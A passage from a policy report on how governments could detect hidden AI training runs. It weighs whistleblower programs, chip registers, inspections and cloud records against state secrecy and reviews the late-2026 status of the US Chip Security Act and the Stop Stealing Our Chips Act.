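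Whistleblower programs lose more effectiveness against states than the other measures Rahman recommends. A state can punish people who talk, forbid newspapers to publish and deny informants any safe way to report. If this reduced each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 500 people would expose the run would fall from over 99% to about 5%. A state can also classify its purchases, refuse inspectors entry and order its cloud companies not to share records. A foreign register may not include chips that the state makes itself.

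A government concealing a run has less control over evidence abroad than at home. Foreign suppliers keep records of the chips they sell, and other governments can gather intelligence without its permission. A bigger operation gives those governments more people to recruit as informants and more communications to intercept.

Combining methods can make up for some of their weaknesses. A register might show that a company cannot account for 5,000 chips, and the company's invoices might lead to a warehouse lease. An employee could then identify the building, and inspectors could find the machines. Baker and colleagues want this overlap so that if an operator avoids one source of evidence, another can still expose them.

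The benefit of using several sources depends on how independent they are. If three independent sources each had an even chance of exposing a run, it would escape all of them only one time in eight. But employees' reports, interviews and local business records can all fail together when a state imposes secrecy, so combining them raises the chance of finding a run by less than if they were independent.

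### Which tools exist now

Investigators already have parts of most of these methods, but few governments have organized them to find training runs:

| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Trackers that US authorities hide in some shipments | A comprehensive register and routine location checks |
| Purchase and financial records | Ordinary audits and analysis of customs data | Audits aimed at undisclosed AI computing |
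| Whistleblower rewards | Programs for financial violations | Rewards for reporting chip smuggling or unauthorized training |
| Inspections | The techniques, and precedents from arms control | A treaty right to inspect suspected AI sites |
| Cloud records | Each company's billing and usage data | Shared counts across companies |
| Chip activity | Classification on cooperative cloud systems | Readings that a machine's owner cannot alter |

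Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that authorities hide trackers in shipments they think smugglers may divert to China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists other methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips.

The main US bill on location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. That version would require exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee approved a revised text in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, and on-site audits are one of the options.

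Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Chip Security Act was still not law on 3 December, when *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reported that Congress was considering location trackers for some chips.

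Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, as calling the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

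The whistleblower bill, called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. Rahman reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it. It is unclear whether the House has acted since then.

Neither bill aims to find training runs. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would not help find a hidden run on chips bought and used in the United States. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only about suspected diversion or tampering. A government looking for a dispersed run could not simply search that data for unusual collections of chips. The whistleblower bill rewards reports of illegal exports, so an employee who revealed an undeclared run on legally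 bought chips would receive nothing.
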